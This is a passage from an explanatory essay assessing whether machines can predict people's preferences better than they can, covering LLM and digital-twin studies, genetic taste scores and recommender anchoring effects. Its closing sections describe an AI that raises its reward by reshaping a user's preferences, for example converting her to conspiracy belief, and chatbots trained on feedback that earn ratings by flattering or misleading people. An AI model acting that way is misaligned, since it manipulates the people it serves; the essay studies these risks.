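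Youyou and her colleagues came closer to testing that when they used personality scores to predict other things, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. For some of these, the computer's scores predicted better than the volunteers' own. But the volunteers had only described their personalities, not predicted their own health. Asking them whether they smoked would have been far more accurate than inferring it from a personality score. When Robbie predicts whether Harriet will like something, it should compare its prediction with her answer to that question, not with a prediction built from her answers to other questions.

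### Choosing a whole life

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller version of Russell's choice between two filmed lives. They wrote 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They showed pairs of these stories to about 3,000 Americans and asked them which life they would prefer for themselves. They gave the same choices to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

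GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model's choices correlated with a person's at 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first, while two people's choices correlated at 0.22. When people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, their two choices correlated at only 0.49.

Each story won about half the time, so a correlation of 0.36 means that the model and the person agreed 68 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people chose at random 30 percent of the time and that, on average, 20 percent of people truly preferred the less popular story. The two ceilings in the table follow from those estimates.

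| What predicts someone's choice between two lives | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| Ceiling for any predictor that gives everyone the same answer | 71% |
| Her own choice four weeks earlier | 74% |
| Ceiling for a predictor that knows each person's stable preference | 85% |

GPT-5.4 was already close to the limit for a system that doesn't distinguish between people. It beat other people mainly because it was good at picking the popular answer and did so consistently. A person's own earlier choice, though quite noisy, beat the model. A more capable model could gain only about three percentage points by better identifying the majority's preference. To gain more, it would have to learn how Harriet differs from the majority.

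To help GPT-5.4 do this, Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version also the person's answers to eight questions about their attitudes to things like money, work and risk. Neither made much difference. The researchers warn against concluding that language models know people's preferences better than the people do.

The model could also get the average right for some purposes and wrong for others. People somewhat favoured whichever story they saw first. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it favoured the later story, with a bias about five times as strong. Reasoning removed most of this bias and improved the model's predictions of people's choices, but made its estimates of what they would pay for a longer life less accurate.

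Machines predict group averages well in other areas too. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* describes image-processing neural networks whose output predicted people's average ratings of how beautiful or arousing pictures were. On average, the networks did about as well as the third of people with the most typical tastes. Averaging removes most of the noise in individual ratings, so predictions of the average can be very accurate. But if Harriet's tastes are unusual, knowing the average may not help her much.

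### Repeating an answer

Machines should do better if they know more about the individual. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted how each person would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and matched 69 percent of their answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 percent of their own earlier answers.

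The often-quoted figure of 85 percent accuracy is the ratio of these two numbers, meaning the model was 85 percent as good at reproducing people's answers as they were themselves. A version given only basic demographic details had a ratio of 71 percent, so much of the score came from facts that a form could collect.

Similar systems have done worse on new questions. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people based on their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less.

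A twin that matched every answer Harriet gave would not show that a machine predicts her tastes better than she does. Suppose 100 people say they would hate durian, but 30 of them would like it. A twin that repeats what they say matches all 100 answers and is right about 70 people's tastes, the same number as the people themselves. Suppose another machine predicts that 25 of them would like durian, and is right about 20 of those 25. It matches only 75 of their answers but is right about 85 people's tastes, because it correctly identifies 20 people who would like durian and 65 of the 70 who wouldn't.

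On a test of repeated answers, the twin would win by 25 points. A machine can predict better than Harriet only if it sometimes contradicts her and is right, but a test that uses her answers as the target counts every contradiction as an error. Such a test also rewards a twin for reproducing non-attitudes and the effects of question wording, as long as she gives the same answer each time. It is still useful for other purposes, such as deciding whether Robbie can fill in a form for her.

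### A poor guide to chemistry

Gilbert's students predicted how much they would enjoy a date better from a stranger's report than from a profile. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tested how well a machine could predict attraction from far more detailed profiles in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* They gave 350 students a questionnaire covering more than 100 traits and preferences, including personality, values and what they wanted in a partner. Each student then went on about 12 four-minute speed dates and rated their attraction to each person.

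Joel and colleagues divided this attraction into how much a student liked dates in general, how much dates in general liked the other person, and what was specific to the pair. The pair-specific part accounted for about 35 percent of the variation, the other person's general popularity for about a quarter, and the student's general tendency to like dates for about an eighth.

A machine learning method that averages thousands of decision trees could predict up to 18 percent of the variation in students' general tendency to be attracted to others and up to 27 percent of the variation in their popularity. It could predict almost none of the attraction that was specific to a pair. Most of the models were slightly less accurate than predicting the same attraction for every couple. The same method predicted 16 to 29 percent of the variation in pair-specific attraction from ratings that students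 made just after each date, so it could find a pattern when the data contained one.

These results help explain why a stranger's report was useful. If one woman enjoys meeting a man, he is probably popular, and the next woman is more likely to enjoy meeting him too. But in these samples, two people's attraction to the same date would correlate at only about 0.25. Harriet can use such a report to avoid a date whom almost everyone finds dull, but she can't use it to predict whether she will get on with a man of average popularity.

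Joel and colleagues didn't ask students to predict their attraction to each person, so the study shows a limit on machine prediction but doesn't show that people predict better. It also relied on questionnaires from a few hundred students of similar age and background. A dating company with records of millions of meetings might find patterns that this study was too small to detect.

### When the model contradicts itself

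Some newer systems use a language model to estimate a person's preferences from a short description, then use its numbers to make decisions. Suppose Robbie gives a model a description of what Harriet likes in a flight, and the model estimates that she would pay at most $300 for a direct flight and $220 for one with a stop. If both flights cost $200, these estimates imply that an $80 rise in the price of the direct one would make her indifferent between them. But when Robbie asks the model how large a rise would make her indifferent, its answer is $30.

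Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models questions like these about flights, apartments and hotels. They found large inconsistencies, especially between estimates for single items and direct comparisons. They asked each question repeatedly and averaged the answers, so random variation alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies.

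If Harriet's preferences fit a single set of dollar values, at least one of the model's answers about the flights must be wrong. Her own answers might not fit one either, as in the preference reversals with two bets. Ford and colleagues measured whether the models' answers were consistent, not whether they were right about anyone. But even with the same model and the same description of Harriet, a system that picks flights using one type of question may choose differently from a system that uses the other. Robbie should ask the model both types of question and, if the answers conflict, ask Harriet.

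### Clicks and second thoughts

Companies usually have far more data on what people click than on what they enjoy. Clicks are also easier to predict, because a system can make millions of predictions a day and check them immediately. Robbie might become much better than Harriet at predicting which video she will watch next. She may plan to watch one video before bed, while Robbie predicts six because she usually watches that many.

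Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have modelled how behavioural data could mislead a platform. In their model, a person has an impulsive side, which decides whether to keep scrolling, and a reflective side, whose judgment determines how much the time was worth to her. The platform sees only how long she stays. It may lengthen her stay by finding content she values more or content she finds harder to resist, and the data may look the same in both cases.

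In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about the posts that the platform's algorithm selected for them and about the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm, which aimed to increase engagement, showed users more political posts expressing anger and more hostility towards the other side than the recent posts did. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it chose. Engagement therefore predicted what they wanted tolerably well in general but badly for political posts.

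Collecting more data of the same kind won't solve the problem. If Robbie predicts that Harriet will click on a video and she does, the prediction was right, but she may still wish that Robbie hadn't shown it to her.

A missing click is ambiguous in the same way as Harriet refusing durian. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues point out that someone may avoid a type of film because she knows she dislikes it or because she isn't sure what it is like, and that asking her what she expects can show which.

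### A verdict by domain

Whether Russell's second claim is true depends on what Robbie is predicting and how much it knows about Harriet.

| What Robbie predicts | Who predicts better | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| How much she will like a particular film | Harriet, unless Robbie has very rich data | People chose which films to watch |
| Which of two films she will like more | Neither, clearly | Few people rated enough films |
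| How much she will enjoy meeting a stranger | Harriet, once she has someone else's report | Small studies, and no machine took part |
| Which of two lives she would choose | Harriet's earlier choice beats GPT-5.4 | A short story leaves out most of a life |
| When she will finish a task | An informed observer | Outsiders can be too optimistic about other goals |
| Whether she will like an unfamiliar food | Unknown | These studies did not test it |

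For everyday choices among familiar kinds of things, Robbie should ask Harriet what she expects and combine her answer with its own prediction. It should give its own prediction more weight when it has a long record of her behaviour and many people have already tried the thing. It should also do so when she is predicting what she will do rather than what she will like.

Russell's claim seems most plausible for durian, since Harriet has little to go on and Robbie might learn a lot from other people's reactions. But records of behaviour are least useful for checking the claim in this case, because people who expect to hate durian rarely eat it. Chen and colleagues suggest a study in which people forecast how much they will like something and researchers then decide what they get. For durian, volunteers and a machine would each predict how much the volunteers would like it, and a random half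 of the volunteers would eat some, including those who would normally refuse. The machine would have to do better than the volunteers at identifying the refusers who turned out to like it.

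## What genetic data can add

DNA could provide evidence about the tastes of people who refuse durian and so leave no purchase records for it. Russell suggests comparing Harriet's DNA with that of people who love or hate the fruit. How much Robbie would learn depends on how genes affect taste. Occasionally a single gene largely determines how a chemical tastes, but most preferences researchers have studied seem to depend on thousands of genetic differences, each with a tiny effect.

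### A bitter chemical and a soapy herb

The best case for Russell's idea is phenylthiocarbamide (PTC), a chemical that tastes very bitter to some people and almost tasteless to others. The difference comes mostly from TAS2R38, a gene for a bitter-taste receptor. The gene has two common versions, taster and non-taster, and everyone inherits one copy of the gene from each parent. According to *Bitter taste receptors*, these versions explain 50 to 80 percent of the variation in people's sensitivity to PTC, so people with the same pair of versions can still differ in sensitivity.

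The gene is a weaker predictor of how bitter a strong dose tastes. In *Differential Activation of TAS2R4 May Recover Ability to Taste Propylthiouracil* (Nolden, Behrens and colleagues, 2024), 243 people rated solutions of a related chemical. TAS2R38 explained 29 percent of the variation in ratings of the strongest solution. Some people with two non-taster copies still found the chemical moderately bitter, perhaps because it also weakly activates a second receptor.

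The effect on liking for actual foods is much smaller. Haydar, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *A Genome-Wide Association Study of Taste Liking in the Danish Population*, asked 6,347 adults how much they liked 44 foods. Only rocket, a bitter salad leaf, showed a clear link with TAS2R38. Each non-taster copy raised liking by 0.12 standard deviations, which implies that the variant explains about 0.6 percent of the variation between people. If you picked one person with two non-taster copies and one with two taster copies, the first would like rocket more about 56 percent of the time.

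May-Wilson, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale GWAS of food liking reveals genetic determinants and genetic correlations*, studied 161,625 people in Britain. They linked TAS2R38 to liking for grapefruit, horseradish, salty foods and alcoholic drinks, but found no convincing link with any vegetable. Haydar and colleagues suggest that rocket is an exception because people eat it raw, which preserves its bitter compounds.

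Coriander resembles durian more closely, because people disagree about it strongly and the cause is probably its smell. For *A genetic variant near olfactory receptor genes influences cilantro preference* (2012), Eriksson, Wu and colleagues asked 14,604 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, all of European ancestry, whether fresh coriander tasted like soap. The variant most clearly linked to their answers lies in a cluster of eight smell-receptor genes. One of these, OR6A2, makes a receptor that responds to several of the chemicals behind coriander's smell. Each copy of one version of the variant lowered the odds of tasting soap by 19%. In a separate group of 11,851 people, each copy lowered the odds of disliking coriander by only 8%.

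If 13 percent of people taste soap overall, those odds imply that about 15 percent of people with no protective copies taste it, compared with 10 percent of people with two. For disliking coriander, the figures are about 27 and 24 percent. Whatever Harriet's result, Robbie's best guess is that she wouldn't taste soap and would like coriander. The variant explains about 0.5 percent of the variation in who tastes soap.

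Durian might still be more like PTC than like coriander, but PTC is one chemical and durian is a mixture of many. The studies of food liking have also found no single variant with an effect as large as the one for PTC. The strongest link May-Wilson and colleagues report is between onions and a smell-receptor gene called OR4K17, with an effect of 0.31 points on a nine-point scale. Hwang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A biologically informed framework for instrument selection in dietary Mendelian randomization*, used the same British survey and found that this gene had its strongest link with garlic. They found no such link in a group of 25-year-olds, but that group was much smaller, so they could have missed it.

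### Adding up thousands of variants

A preference can depend heavily on genes even if no single gene matters much. Researchers estimate the total influence by studying twins. **Heritability** is the share of the variation between people, in a given population and environment, that genetic differences account for. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest estimate is

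heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If identical twins' liking for a cheese correlates at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.35, the heritability of that liking is 50 percent. This assumes that genetic effects add up and that identical twins don't grow up in more similar conditions than fraternal twins. The twin studies that May-Wilson and colleagues cite put the heritability of food preferences at around 50 percent.

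Twin studies don't show which genetic differences matter, so they give Robbie nothing to look for in Harriet's DNA. For that, researchers use a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests millions of variants one at a time for a link with a trait. As *A Brief Review of Genetic Approaches to the Study of Food Preferences* explains, this amounts to about a million independent tests, so researchers usually accept only links that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests. They can then combine the results into a **polygenic score**, a prediction made by adding up many small genetic effects:

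score = b₁ · x₁ + b₂ · x₂ + … + bₙ · xₙ

Here x₁ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) a person has of one version of the first variant, and b₁ is that version's estimated effect.

May-Wilson and colleagues ran a GWAS for each of 139 foods and drinks, which volunteers had rated from 1 to 9, and found 1,401 links between genetic variants and liking. On average, common variants accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in how much people liked a food and 4 percent of the variation in how much of it they ate. Of the 235 links the team could check in other groups of people, 82.5 percent had effects in the same direction, but only 26 percent were statistically significant. The volunteers were also healthier and better educated than the public, and on average they said they liked liver more than fizzy drinks.

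The gap between 8 and 50 percent is typical. Rare variants that these studies miss may account for some of it, and twin studies may add to it by overestimating heritability. But a score built only from common variants can't explain more of the variation than those variants account for, however many people researchers recruit.

Preferences about risk are even harder to predict. Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019), in *Genome-wide association analyses of risk tolerance and risky behaviors*, analysed data on more than 900,000 people who answered questions such as "Would you describe yourself as someone who takes risks?" They found 124 variants associated with risk tolerance, none of which explained more than 0.02 percent of the variation. Their polygenic score explained 1.6 percent, although twin studies put heritability at about 30 percent. They also checked 15 genes that smaller studies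 had tested for links with risk-taking, and could not reproduce the main results.

Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues say in their *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that these results cannot meaningfully predict one person's risk tolerance. They expect that scores from larger samples might eventually explain 5 to 9 percent of the variation in risk tolerance.

Later work has improved the data more than the prospects for predicting an individual's preferences. Alemu, Terskaya and colleagues (2025) updated a shared collection of polygenic scores, which now covers 61 traits and has stronger scores for 16 of them. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* examined how strongly 134,935 people preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Common genetic variants accounted for about 10 percent of the variation, and the one variant that the team had reported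 in an earlier, smaller study did not replicate. Hwang and colleagues tested whether 1,214 variants in taste and smell receptor genes were linked to food liking. The best-supported variant for a single food explained 0.11 percent of the variation in liking for onions, and 0.48 percent among the 25-year-olds.

### How often a score would be right

Percentages of variation are hard to relate to a decision about ice cream. The square root of the share explained gives the correlation between score and trait, so a score that explains 2 percent has a correlation of 0.14. Suppose Robbie uses it to guess which of two randomly chosen people likes durian more. If the scores and the liking both follow a bell curve and have a straight-line relationship,

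chance of ranking them correctly = ½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. For a correlation of 0.14, the chance is 54.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for tossing a coin.

| Variation explained | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly | What would achieve this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 0.03 | 51% | Hwang and colleagues' onion variant |
| 1.6% | 0.13 | 54% | The 2019 score for risk tolerance |
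| 2% | 0.14 | 54.5% | A slightly better score |
| 8% | 0.28 | 59% | A perfect score from common variants for an average food |
| 40% | 0.63 | 72% | A perfect score for a trait that is 40% heritable |
| 50% | 0.71 | 75% | A perfect score for food, if the twin estimates are right |
| 65% | 0.81 | 80% | The imaginary durian test |

The "perfect" rows assume that researchers know the exact effect of every relevant variant and that those effects add together. All the rows assume that both people come from a population like the one in which researchers measured the score. The rows also describe how well a score ranks people's recorded answers. Those answers contain noise, so a score would rank people's stable tastes a little better.

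The same formula gives the chance that someone with an above-average score also has an above-average liking for durian. The imaginary genetic test in the ice-cream shop was right 80 percent of the time. To match it, a score would have to explain about 65 percent of the variation in liking, which is more than the heritability of a typical food preference.

These are averages over everyone, but in Russell's example Harriet has a strong predisposition. Suppose that half of all people like durian and that Harriet's score is two standard deviations below average, in the lowest 2 or 3 percent. With a perfect score for a trait that is 40 percent heritable, her chance of liking durian would be only about 5 percent, and Robbie could be nearly as sure as Russell imagines. With a score that explains 2 percent of the variation, her chance would still be 39 percent. Russell's scenario is therefore possible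 in principle for a few people, but not with current scores.

In the ice-cream shop, where Harriet starts with even odds, the 2 percent score would change her order only if her result fell in roughly the lowest quarter. By the earlier figures, the score would be worth about 1.5 points to her, compared with 41.5 for a free spoonful.

### Scores that stop working elsewhere

Nearly all the studies above used people of European ancestry, and the genetic scores from those studies predict less well for everyone else. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of quantitatively measured generalized anxiety symptoms* shows the same pattern for anxiety rather than preferences. Its score explained 2.9 percent of the variation in symptoms in a European-ancestry sample, 1.4 percent in an African-ancestry sample and 1.2 percent in a South Asian one.

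One reason is that most variants in a score are only markers. They predict a trait because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that affects it, and those patterns of inheritance differ between populations. One version of a variant can also be more common in one population than another, and its effects may depend on how people live.

A genetic variant may explain little of the difference between groups, as with the soapy taste of coriander. Eriksson and colleagues found that 13 percent of people of European ancestry tasted soap in coriander, compared with 4 percent of a small South Asian sample. The protective version of the variant was equally common in both groups. South Asian cooking uses a lot of coriander, so familiarity may account for some of the difference, though the study didn't test this.

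Scores can also lose accuracy when researchers compare siblings. *Influences of genetic factors for educational attainment and cognitive functions* reports that a polygenic score for education explained up to 1.6 percent of the variation in how often people ate fruit. The same genes seem unlikely to make fruit taste better, but parents who carry variants associated with longer schooling may earn more and buy more fruit, so their children inherit the variants and also grow up with more fruit at home. Siblings grow up with the same fruit at home, so it can't help a score predict which of them eats more.

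Robbie doesn't need to know why a score works, as long as Harriet resembles the people researchers used to build it. But if she was adopted, a score that partly reflects what parents buy may mislead Robbie. Other circumstances matter too. *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* found that the relation between an education score and people's attitudes to risk and delay depended on whether they had grown up disadvantaged.

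### A paper strip or a DNA test

Even where genes have a large effect, Robbie may have an easier way to find out what someone likes than testing her genes. Researchers can test whether someone tastes PTC by putting a strip of treated paper on her tongue, which *Sensitivity of Genome-Wide-Association Signals to Phenotyping Strategy* describes as quick and reasonably accurate. The strip also picks up the effects of other genes and of experience, which a test for TAS2R38 would miss, and giving her a bite of durian has the same advantage over a genetic test.

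Purchase history can also make DNA redundant. Harriet's reactions to blue cheese and raw onion already reflect whatever genes affect her liking for strong smells. Suppose her history lets Robbie explain 30 percent of the variation in liking for a new food, which corresponds to ranking 68.4 percent of pairs correctly. Adding a genetic score that explains 2 percent by itself would raise that to 69.1 percent if it didn't overlap with her history, and to less if it did.

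DNA is most likely to help when Robbie has no such history, or when trying something is dangerous, expensive or irreversible. Of the things in these studies, alcohol comes closest to such a case. May-Wilson and colleagues linked a variant in ADH1B, a gene involved in breaking down alcohol, to liking for most alcoholic drinks, probably because a by-product builds up in some people and makes them feel unwell. Robbie could warn Harriet of this before her first drink, although she could also find out by having a small one. Even weak evidence could be useful for something like parenthood, which she can't sample, but a score as weak as the one for risk tolerance would barely change the odds that she would like it.

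None of these studies tested genetic prediction against people's own forecasts. The food studies covered only foods people already knew. The British questionnaire let people answer that they had never tried a food, and Hwang and colleagues left those answers out. A genetic score for liking durian built from such data would therefore leave out people who refuse to try it, much as purchase records do. The study of risk tolerance predicted how people described themselves, so anyone could give a more accurate answer than the score by answering the question directly. The durian experiment described earlier would test Russell's claim if the machine also had the volunteers' DNA.

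### Whose DNA it is

Harriet can't share her DNA without revealing something about her family. If her data show that she has two non-taster copies of TAS2R38, Robbie can infer that each of her biological parents has at least one and that any child she has will too. Her relatives may never have agreed to this. This matters little for bitter taste, but the genetic data Robbie keeps to predict her tastes can also contain medical information. Karlsson Linnér and colleagues found that variants associated with risk tolerance overlap with those for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. In a group of 66,917 hospital patients, polygenic scores for impatience were associated with 212 medical conditions.

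Beauchamp and colleagues worry that insurers could misuse such results. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and most employers from discriminating based on genetic information, including information about relatives, but it doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats genetic data as a special category, which a company may process only with explicit consent or on another specific legal ground. Harriet could consent for herself, but her brother, who shares about half of the variants that make her DNA informative, would have no say.

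## Predictions that change what a person wants

If Robbie tells Harriet that she will love a film, she may rate it more highly than she otherwise would have. Robbie's prediction then looks accurate partly because Robbie made it. Most of the comparisons so far between machines and people did not account for this possibility.

In the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that a social media algorithm designed to get clicks can find posts that a user already likes, or it can change the user so that their clicks become easier to predict. He argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm can get more clicks by making users more extreme. This argument about incentives doesn't show how much any real feed has changed its users. The experimental evidence is about smaller effects.

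### A number on the screen

*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 206 people watched the same television episode and rated it from 1 to 5. Before rating it, many of them saw what looked like a recommender system's prediction of their rating. The researchers had set this number to 1.5 or 4.5, regardless of who was watching. In other experiments, they raised or lowered a real system's predictions.

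The team's later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), reports that raising or lowering the predicted rating people see by one star moves their own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television programmes, songs and jokes, even when people had only just finished watching or listening, so poor memory can't be the whole explanation. The same team's journal article, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, reports that the effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

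Predictions can also change how much people will pay. In one set of experiments, people named their own price for songs after hearing a sample, and they offered almost 20 percent more for each star the researchers had added to the predicted rating.

Robbie can avoid much of this bias by leaving out predicted ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues found no detectable bias when people saw a list of top recommendations without them. When the researchers showed predicted ratings, none of the seven formats they tried removed the bias, though graphics caused less of it than numerals.

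### How an accuracy score goes up

Suppose that the pull is always proportional to the gap between Robbie's prediction and Harriet's own opinion:

reported rating = own rating + 0.35 × (prediction − own rating)

Robbie predicts her ratings of four films and is wrong by one star each time.

| Film | Robbie's prediction | Her rating if she doesn't see it | Her rating if she does |
|---|---|---|---|
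| A | 3 | 2 | 2.35 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.65 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4.35 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4.65 |

Showing her the predictions cuts Robbie's average error from 1 star to 0.65 stars and raises the correlation between predictions and ratings from 0.60 to 0.82, even though Robbie knows no more about her taste than before. If Robbie then learns from these ratings, it will treat its own influence on them as information about her.

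To find out how accurate it really is, Robbie can record a prediction for every film but hide a random half of the predictions until she has rated those films. If the error is 1 star for the hidden predictions and 0.65 for the ones she saw first, the difference is due to Robbie's influence on her ratings.

MovieLens shows members its predictions, so this effect may have made the site look more accurate than it was in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. The members' own guesses were still more accurate than the site's predictions. But someone who has guessed four stars may later lean towards giving four stars, so the members' accuracy could be overstated too.

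### Options that never come up

Robbie can also look accurate by never offering Harriet anything that might prove it wrong. Suppose it predicts how many stars she would give each of 100 ice-cream flavours, then offers her only the 20 it predicts she will like. Its measured error, averaged over those 20, is 0.5 stars. Its average error on the other 80 would be 1.5 stars, but she never tries them. Across all 100 flavours, its average error is 1.3 stars.

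Adomavicius and colleagues explain that recommender systems collect skewed data in this way by design, because they mostly show people things they are likely to rate highly. One remedy is to give each rating a weight of

1 ÷ (probability that Robbie would observe it)

If Robbie picks 4 of the 80 neglected flavours at random and Harriet agrees to try them, each flavour had a 1 in 20 chance of being picked, so each rating counts 20 times. If those four are typical, the estimated error is (20 × 0.5 + 80 × 1.5) ÷ 100, or 1.3, which is correct. The method can't help with a flavour that Robbie would never offer or Harriet would always refuse.

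There is good evidence that recommenders skew the data. The evidence that they stop people from discovering their own tastes is weaker and comes mainly from models. In Chan and colleagues' model, for example, Robbie keeps serving vanilla after one bad durian. Real people also hear about durian from friends and see it in shops. But if Harriet relies on Robbie for most of her choices, they may never learn that Robbie's low prediction for durian was wrong.

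### An AI that predicted nothing

A prediction can affect Harriet even if she never sees it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. People could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

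In the first study, 41 percent of people left the dollar behind, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel determined what was in Box B. In a larger second study, 42 to 45 percent left it behind with an AI, compared with 15 percent with a random device.

No AI had predicted anything, so the share of earnings people lost by leaving the dollar depended on what the researchers had put in Box B. Someone who left the dollar got $3 instead of $4 if Box B was full, and nothing instead of $1 if it was empty. Across the first two studies, participants' decisions to leave the dollar would reduce average earnings by 10.7 percent if Box B was always full and by 42.9 percent if it was always empty.

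People may have treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. If the AI is right with probability p, someone who reasons this way expects 3p dollars from Box B alone and p + 4(1 − p) dollars from both boxes, so she should leave the dollar only if p is above two thirds. In the second study, people estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 or 63 percent on average, slightly below that threshold. Those who left the dollar also didn't rate the AI as clearly more accurate than those who took it did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how strongly they felt they should act as they had expected to.

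The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In hypothetical scenarios, such as deciding whether to attend a job interview when another employer had supposedly predicted that decision, 11 percent of participants gave up the extra option when there was no prediction, 27 percent when an AI had made one, and 37 percent when a human expert had.

In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted the same choice for a given person, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some of the rise may be ordinary learning from rewards. Accuracy rose when the AI predicted that people would take both boxes. Those people found Box B empty every time, which is a good reason to start taking Box A as well. When the AI predicted that people would take only Box B, they became no more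 likely to do so.

Presumably everyone in these experiments wanted more money throughout, so the supposed prediction changed their choices but not what they wanted. A machine that learns preferences from choices could easily miss this and might infer that Harriet doesn't care about a dollar.

Predictions can also provoke people. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) trained an AI to predict how much money people would share with a stranger. People who saw their own prediction before deciding gave less than people who received none. Giving fell most when a human overseer had deliberately withheld the prediction. If Robbie hides predictions to test their accuracy, it should get Harriet's agreement in advance and choose which ones to hide at random, so that she doesn't read anything into a missing prediction.

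### Learning, changing or just saying so

Suppose Harriet gives durian ice cream 2 stars. Robbie then shows her a prediction of 4, and the next time she eats it she gives it 4. Perhaps the prediction made her notice a flavour she had overlooked, and she found she liked it, which would be a preference update. Perhaps it gave her a liking she didn't have before, which would be a preference change. Or she may enjoy the ice cream exactly as much as before and have adjusted her rating to match the prediction. All three explanations fit both ratings, and she might buy the same ice cream afterwards in each case.

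The experiments with altered predictions count against the idea that people were simply discovering their tastes. The researchers raised some predictions and lowered others, regardless of what the viewer liked, and ratings moved in the same direction as the predictions. The raised and lowered ratings can't both have been getting closer to viewers' true tastes. But this doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed either. A real preference change should last after the prediction is gone, and Adomavicius and colleagues say that little research has examined whether the bias lasts even a day.

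Robbie could learn more by waiting a month and serving Harriet the ice cream without a label or a prediction. If her rating falls back to 2, she probably never came to like it more. If it stays at 4, Robbie still has to work out whether she discovered a liking she already had or acquired a new one. Robbie could compare her with similar people who ate as much durian without seeing a prediction. If they came to like it too, eating it was probably enough to raise her rating without the prediction, though eating it can also change tastes.

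*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies a similar point to people whose moral judgments shift over time, arguing that developers need to understand why a judgment changed before deciding whether to follow it. Developers might give later answers more weight if the change came from careful thought, while random variation calls for methods that tolerate noise.

### When Robbie can choose her preferences

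In the assistance games described earlier, Robbie tries to discover θ, a fixed, hidden description of what Harriet wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change over time, partly because of what the machine does. The paper's θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, including beliefs, emotions and preferences, so the model itself doesn't separate belief updates from preference changes.

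The paper's main example, retold here with Harriet, involves conspiracy theories. At each step, Robbie can show her a conspiracy theory or do nothing. She hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns her into a believer, and she scores each further one +100. If Robbie adds up the scores she gives at the time, three conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A Robbie that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert her, against the wishes she starts with.

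Using her original preferences throughout avoids this, but only if she starts out as a sceptic. If she is already a believer when Robbie first meets her, it will keep showing her conspiracy theories, and if she loses interest it will try to win her back. Asking her again at regular intervals may not help, because as a believer she will ask for more of them.

Following someone's original preferences can also mean changing that person. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that follows his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he is.

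Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring the machine's behaviour and find a weakness in each.

| What Robbie tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | Robbie gains by making her easier to please |
| Her preferences at the end | Robbie may do anything she will later approve of |
| Her preferences at the start | She can't change her mind, or ends up miserable |
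| The preferences she would have had without Robbie | Robbie can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Her preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | Robbie may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her immediate reaction only | Robbie may offer clickbait and can't plan ahead |
| One "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
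| Every set she might have, each of which must rate Robbie at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to the second row. People judge a reply after reading it, so a model can get better ratings by flattering or misleading them.

Making Robbie plan less far ahead isn't a reliable fix. Suppose changing Harriet's tastes loses 20 points once and then gains 1 point a day. A Robbie that plans less than 20 days ahead has no reason to change them. But clickbait gains points immediately and does its damage later, so a short-sighted Robbie will choose it even when a far-sighted one might not.

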